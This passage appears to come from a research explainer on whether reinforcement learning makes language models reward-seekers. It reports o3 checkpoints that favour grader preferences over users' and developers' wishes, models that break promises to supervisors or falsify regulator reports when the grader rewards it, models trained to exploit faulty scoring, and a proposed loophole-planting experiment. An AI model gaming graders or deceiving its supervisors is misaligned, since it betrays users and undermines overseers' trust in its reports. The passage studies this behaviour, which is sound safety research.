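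The later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more than the earlier ones did, even when these conflicted with explicit preferences of users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and changed less. Longer training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

The researchers repeated the test with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the work. The researchers trained one copy on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy on documents in which the reverse was true. At the early checkpoint, the two copies behaved similarly. At the late one, whether the model kept its promise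 depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. A second task, about falsifying reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

To check the measure, they applied it to models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit faulty scoring. This training raised the gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which also developed a weaker tendency to exploit scoring. The 33-point gap in gpt-oss-120b before this training suggests that an ordinary model can have a sizeable gap, so the trend over o3's training is more informative than any single value.

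The o3 result is about the length of training, since every checkpoint came from the same run and nobody changed the number of environments. The risk therefore applies as much to spending more RL compute on a fixed set of environments as to adding new ones. Long practice against the same few checkers could plausibly also teach a model their particular weaknesses.

The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original, but anyone can examine the model it used. Olmo's RL may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect.

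### Testing variety directly

Neither of these studies varied the number of environments. The experiments that did, such as those with RLVE and SCALER, compared models only by how many problems they solved, so they give no evidence on whether variety makes reward-seeking more or less common. The argument that variety affects reward-seeking rests on mathematical models.

To test directly whether variety encourages reward-seeking, a researcher could plant a different loophole in each environment's verifier and train copies of a model on 4, 16 and 256 environments with equal compute. The researcher would then test each copy on unfamiliar environments with new loopholes. If variety does encourage reward-seeking, the copies trained on more environments should find the new loopholes more often, even after allowing for their greater skill at solving problems. Using the same loophole everywhere would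 be less informative, because a model could reuse it.

A parallel set of runs with sound verifiers would matter more to a careful developer. If those models also became more responsive to what a grader rewards as the number of environments grew, better verifiers would not be enough to prevent it. The researcher would also need to test for motives other than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.
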